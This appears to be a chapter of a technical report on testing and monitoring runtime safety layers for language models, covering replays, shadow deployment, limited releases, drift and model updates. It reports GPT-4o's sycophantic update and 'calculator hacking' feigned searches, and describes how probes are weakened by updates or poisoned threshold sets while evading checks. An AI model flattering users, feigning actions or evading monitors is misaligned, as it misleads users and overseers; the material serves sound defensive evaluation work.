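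Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven. When smaller changes are included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

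The replay is useful, but a much simpler forecast did about as well for GPT-5.4. Assuming that every rate would stay as it was under GPT-5.2 was more accurate than the replay in nine of the 20 categories, and the replay did no better on OpenAI's overall score. The replay was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, so it is most useful as a warning that a rate is about to change.

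The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2. To find the cause, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own live conversations. The model and traffic were the same, so any remaining gap had to come from the replay software. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects that its replay software generated replies differently from its production software, which is the sort of mismatch the earlier check is meant to catch.

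Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because testers can't let an unreleased model delete real files to see whether it would. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools in a study of 120,000 sessions of its employees using Codex, its coding agent. A judge model then compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. At first it picked wrong in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, after the simulating model got access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only connections to outside services. The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so they may have had the same blind spots.

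OpenAI measured bad replies by a model, not mistakes by a runtime layer. Testing a new layer on stored conversations is harder because the old layer has already shaped them. If the old detector refused to tell the man with the mouldy bathroom whether bleach and ammonia are safe together, the file contains the refusal and his later message about stinging eyes. A new detector that would have answered his first question has to judge that later message, even though he would never have written it if the first question had been allowed. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from replaying several turns, but it was estimating how often bad replies occur, so the result may not apply to a tracker, which depends on what happens over several turns.

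Replays also cover only the conversations the developer is allowed to use. OpenAI left out business accounts, temporary chats, traffic from other companies' apps and conversations with attached files, so its results would be of little use for judging a detector meant for long documents. Very rare events are likely to be absent too. If something happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

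A developer with no past traffic can start with public chats. When OpenAI used the public WildChat dataset instead of its own recent conversations, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 rather than 1.75. Its chats come from people using older OpenAI models, so the dataset may work less well for other companies' products.

### Running the layer without acting on its decisions

A shadow deployment only records the layer's decisions, so users get the same replies as before. The developer can test the layer on current messages and real replies, under a realistic server load. Cunningham and colleagues measured their final system's 0.05% flag rate in a shadow deployment that ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

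At that rate, a million exchanges would produce 500 alarms, give or take about 45 by chance if the alarms were independent. Unusual weeks are a bigger concern. For example, a month that includes Christmas may not be typical for a product people use at work. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical kind of bad reply varied more during one model's time in production than from one model to the next, although changes to the instructions may explain part of this.

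Anthropic measured misses separately by paying people to attack the system. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to most of eight forbidden questions. Their prompts were nothing like the traffic in the shadow deployment, which came from ordinary users, almost none of whom were attacking, so the two tests measured different things.

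Shadow deployment is especially good for comparing two detectors. For example, both can run silently on the same million exchanges, and people can then label every exchange that either one flags.

| Flagged by | Exchanges | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 300 | 80 | 220 |
| Old detector only | 200 | 5 | 195 |
| New detector only | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The old detector caught 85 harmful exchanges and the new one caught 90, so the new detector's recall is about 1.06 times the old one's (90/85). The developer can calculate this ratio without knowing the total number of harmful exchanges, because the total cancels out. The new detector also raised 105 fewer false alarms. But the developer can't determine from these labels how many harmful exchanges both detectors missed, which could be 20 or 500.

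The comparison is unfair if the old detector is already intervening in live replies. When it stops a reply halfway, the new detector never receives the second half, which it might have flagged. To avoid this, the developer can compare the two only on text that both received.

The test is still open-loop, so only a tracker's first decision to intervene in each conversation is informative. Suppose the tracker would have calmed an argument on the fifth turn. In shadow mode the argument continues, the score keeps rising, and the tracker also records interventions on the sixth, seventh and eighth turns. Counting all four would greatly exaggerate how often it would intervene in live use. Testing steering is different because the model has to write a steered reply before there is anything to evaluate. For a small share of messages, the developer can have the model write a second, steered reply that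 the user doesn't see, and compare it with the one the user received.

### Releasing to some users and comparing them with others

In a limited release, the layer begins to act, but only for a randomly chosen share of users. The rest form a comparison group. The developer should assign users, rather than individual messages, to the groups, since an intervention affects what the same person writes next. Both groups should run at the same time, because comparing this week with last week would mix the layer's effect with ordinary variation in traffic.

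A harmful effect can be hard to detect if the layer rarely acts. Suppose it wrongly interrupts 1% of users in a week. Normally 10% of users don't come back the following week, but 20% of those it interrupts don't. Over the whole group, the share rises only from 10% to 10.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 1.4 million users in each group.

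Running the layer silently in the comparison group solves most of this problem. The developer can then compare people whom the layer interrupted with people whom it would have interrupted. The difference is now between 20% and 10%, and about 200 of these people in each group are enough to detect it. If the layer interrupts 1% of users, each group needs about 20,000 users. As in the shadow deployment, the comparison should start from each user's first intervention, because the two groups' conversations differ after that.

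The same approach works for other reactions. The developer can count how many people rephrase the question, receive a second false alarm, or get their answer within two turns. The developer can then check whether the simulated users in the earlier tests behaved similarly.

A limited release is a poor way to measure how often a layer misses harmful exchanges. If each group has 20,000 users who have ten exchanges each, and one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, each group will contain about 20 harmful exchanges. That is too few to distinguish a recall of 90% from one of 80%, even if someone found them all. For severe harms, leaving the comparison group unprotected may also be unacceptable, in which case that group can keep the old layer.

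Users' apparent preferences can also mislead developers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

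OpenAI had retrained the model, partly using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the cause doesn't apply directly to a separate layer, but the measurement problem does. Pupils might prefer the homework app if a steering layer accidentally made it more flattering, and like it less if the layer made it franker, as intended. The developer therefore has to score the behaviour on a random sample of replies from both groups and treat users' ratings as separate evidence. Doubts from experienced testers are also a reason to write a new test before going ahead. An advantage of a separate layer is that the developer can usually switch it off without replacing the model.

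### When the traffic changes

After a full release, a product's users and what they ask about keep changing. A university might buy access for its chemistry students, or news of a security flaw might lead thousands of programmers to ask about the same attack.

The flag rate is the easiest warning sign to track, but it doesn't identify the cause of a change. Suppose a detector used to raise 590 alarms per million exchanges, of which 90 were correct, and now raises 1,180. Harmful requests may have become twice as common, or a new harmless topic may be causing false alarms. Reviewers can distinguish these by labelling a few hundred of the current alarms. If about 15% are still correct, both harmful requests and false alarms have roughly doubled. If the share has fallen to about 8%, the extra alarms are almost all false.

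A steady flag rate can also hide a change. The chemistry students might add 200 false alarms while attackers learn a wording that avoids 50 correct flags and a quiet month removes 150 other false alarms, leaving the total unchanged. The developer should therefore record the distribution of scores, separately for each language, length and type of customer. If most harmless messages used to score far below the threshold and now score just below it, false alarms may soon rise even though the flag rate hasn't changed yet.

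If the developer retrains the detector on recent chats to cover new topics, they should keep using the old test set alongside the new one. If they instead replace the test set every month, they can't tell whether a better score comes from a better detector or from easier test chats.

### When the model under the layer changes

Model updates are a particular problem for probes because they change the activations that probes read. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small models, updated the models without retraining the probes, and counted how often AUROC fell by at least 0.05. This happened in 1.9% of cases after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money, and in 43% after further training with LoRA, a common method that adds a small set of new weights.

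Large drops were also more common for some probe subjects than others, occurring in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal data but only 8% for probes that predict refusals. A developer with limited time for rechecking can use such differences to decide where to start, although Duan tested only four probe subjects, one of them with artificial data.

A probe's false alarm rate can also change sharply while its AUROC stays almost the same. Shire and Kim, who reported the fifteenfold rise in false alarms described earlier, tested 18 combinations of model update and dataset, and AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine combinations, most of which compared a raw model with its chat version. In the other nine, which resemble ordinary updates more closely, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The table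 shows the four of these nine that were new releases of a chat model. The threshold was originally set for 1% false alarms.

| Update | False alarm rate, new ÷ old | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 | 2.25 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
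| Qwen2 7B Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.03 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.17 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |

The Mistral update is the most worrying because the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before, while false alarms almost disappeared. Users would have complained less, and the flag rate would have looked excellent. The Llama update caused a similar shift in the opposite direction, which would at least have led users to complain.

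Shire and Kim propose a check that needs no new labels. The developer keeps the harmless messages that originally set the threshold *T*, runs them through the updated model, and compares the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores before and after:

estimated change in false alarms = Q((*T* − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((*T* − μ₀)/σ₀).

Q(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above *x*. Suppose the scores of harmless messages had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and *T* is 2.33, so about 1% of them exceeded it. If the update moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the share above *T* becomes Q(1.66), or about 4.8%. The check raises a warning if the estimated rate at least doubles or at least halves.

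The check uses the mean and standard deviation of all 1,000 stored messages' scores. Counting the messages above the threshold would be more direct, but with a 1% target only about ten are above it, so the count is noisy. In the first group of updates, tested at many points in each model's computation, the check caught about 92% of the damaging changes and correctly passed about 90% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUROC limits caught 2% of the damaging changes.

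The developer can fix this fairly easily by recalculating the threshold from the stored harmless messages, using their scores under the new model. In the nine cases of the first group, this brought the false alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. But the stored messages need protection from tampering. With a 1% target and 1,000 messages, the threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score. If someone adds ten harmful messages with very high scores, those messages take the top ten places and raise the threshold. In Shire and Kim's experiment, the probe then flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

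If the update has also damaged the ranking, a new threshold isn't enough. Duan's remedy is to run the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fit a map that converts the new activations back into the old form. Judged by AUROC, this repaired all 111 damaged cases he tried. When Shire and Kim tried similar maps, one map left the false alarm rate well off target in every case, so a developer who uses such a map should recalculate the threshold afterwards.

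Frequent recalculation also raises the chance that at least one threshold will be set too low. Gao notes that a statistical guarantee for one threshold doesn't extend to a series of redeployments. If each new threshold has a 5% chance of allowing too many false alarms, and the developer sets ten of them independently over a year, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will allow too many.

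Detectors that read text don't depend on the model's activations, but an update can still change the replies they have to check. Chishti and colleagues propose that companies using a hosted model treat each update like a new version of any other software component. The company first writes down measurable requirements, called "production contracts". It then groups its tests by type of risk, and a "compatibility gate" holds back the update if any group falls below its limit. For a runtime layer, the contracts might require that at most 2% of harmless security questions trigger an alarm and that the detector catch at least 90% of a fixed set of harmful replies. Because each group has its own limit, an improvement on ordinary questions can't hide a failure on security questions.

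In a small trial of the idea, they ran 25 programming prompts by hand on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Results for passwords and databases stayed fairly stable from model to model, while those for structured data formats often changed. One database function passed every test on one day and failed one the next. They take this as a sign that the provider changed something without announcing it, but it could also be chance. If a model passes a given test 90% of the time, one failure the next day would not be surprising, especially among 25 prompts.

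The same uncertainty can make the gate fail when nothing has changed. If a company checks 20 kinds of risk and each check has a 5% chance of failing this way, at least one will fail in about 64% of updates, assuming the checks are independent. Engineers would soon learn to ignore the gate. The company can demand stronger evidence from each check, or automatically repeat a failed check on new examples before anyone looks at it. Chishti and colleagues leave the choice of limits as an open problem. If the provider replaces the model for everyone, a company can't refuse the update, but it can still use the results to change its threshold or switch to a fallback.

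### Finding the cases the layer missed

Alarms are easy to review because the layer has already picked them out. To find its misses, people have to read exchanges that it didn't flag, and the obvious way of doing this fails when harm is rare.

Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges and finds nothing harmful. If a fraction *p* of all unflagged exchanges were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls below 5% when *p* is above about 0.1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of unflagged exchanges are harmful.

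When harm is rare, finding no harmful exchanges in an audit of 3,000 unflagged ones is weak evidence that a guardrail layer works. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a layer that catches nothing would still pass this audit about 74% of the time, because 3,000 exchanges would contain only 0.3 harmful ones on average. To show with 95% confidence that the layer misses no more than half of the harmful exchanges, the auditor would have to read about 60,000 unflagged ones without finding any harm.

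Sampling by score makes much better use of the auditor's time. Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, and the detector catches 60. The other 40 are among the unflagged exchanges, and most of them have scores not far below the threshold.

| Score | Unflagged exchanges | Harmful ones missed | Exchanges the auditor reads | Harmful ones the auditor expects to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
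| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 30 | 2,000 | 6 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 6 | 700 | 0.05 |
| Low | about 900,000 | 4 | 300 | 0.001 |

The auditor still reads 3,000 exchanges but now expects to find about six harmful ones, compared with 0.12 in a random sample. Each exchange read in the top group represents five, so six finds suggest about 30 misses in that group. With so few finds, the real number could be from about 11 to 65. Even 11 misses would mean that the detector's recall is at most about 85%. The auditor must weight the results this way because six in 3,000 would otherwise look like a rate of 0.2%, about 50 times the true one.

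This method finds near misses. It is almost useless for finding harmful exchanges that the detector scores as completely innocent, such as an attack in a style absent from its training data. Reading 300 clean exchanges out of 900,000 rules out almost nothing. The auditor needs another way to choose what to read, such as the scores of a different kind of detector. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* likewise suggests oversampling risky conversations, then correcting for it, to estimate the rate of failures too rare for an ordinary replay.

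Users' reactions are another source of evidence about failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to detect and diagnose a model's unknown failures from how people respond to it. This should work well for finding a runtime layer's false alarms, since people often object to undeserved refusals. It should work less well for misses, because someone who gets the dangerous instructions they wanted has no reason to complain.

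The developer can also keep a private set of labelled harmful messages and regularly run them through the live system. Shire and Kim used such a set, which they call a canary, against an attacker who controls a model update and uses it to weaken a probe. For one of three kinds of harm, three of the attacker's five attempts cut the probe's recall by at least ten percentage points without setting off the checks on AUROC or on the estimated change in false alarms. The canary, which had 47 to 99 harmful prompts for each kind of harm, detected all three. Shire and Kim designed it after scoring the attacks, and the attacker wasn't trying to evade it.

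A canary set can reveal that a layer has stopped catching something it used to catch, whether the cause is an attack, an update or a software fault, but only if the set includes that kind of harm. The misses that auditors find should therefore be added to the set, with new wordings, so that the next update has to pass them too.
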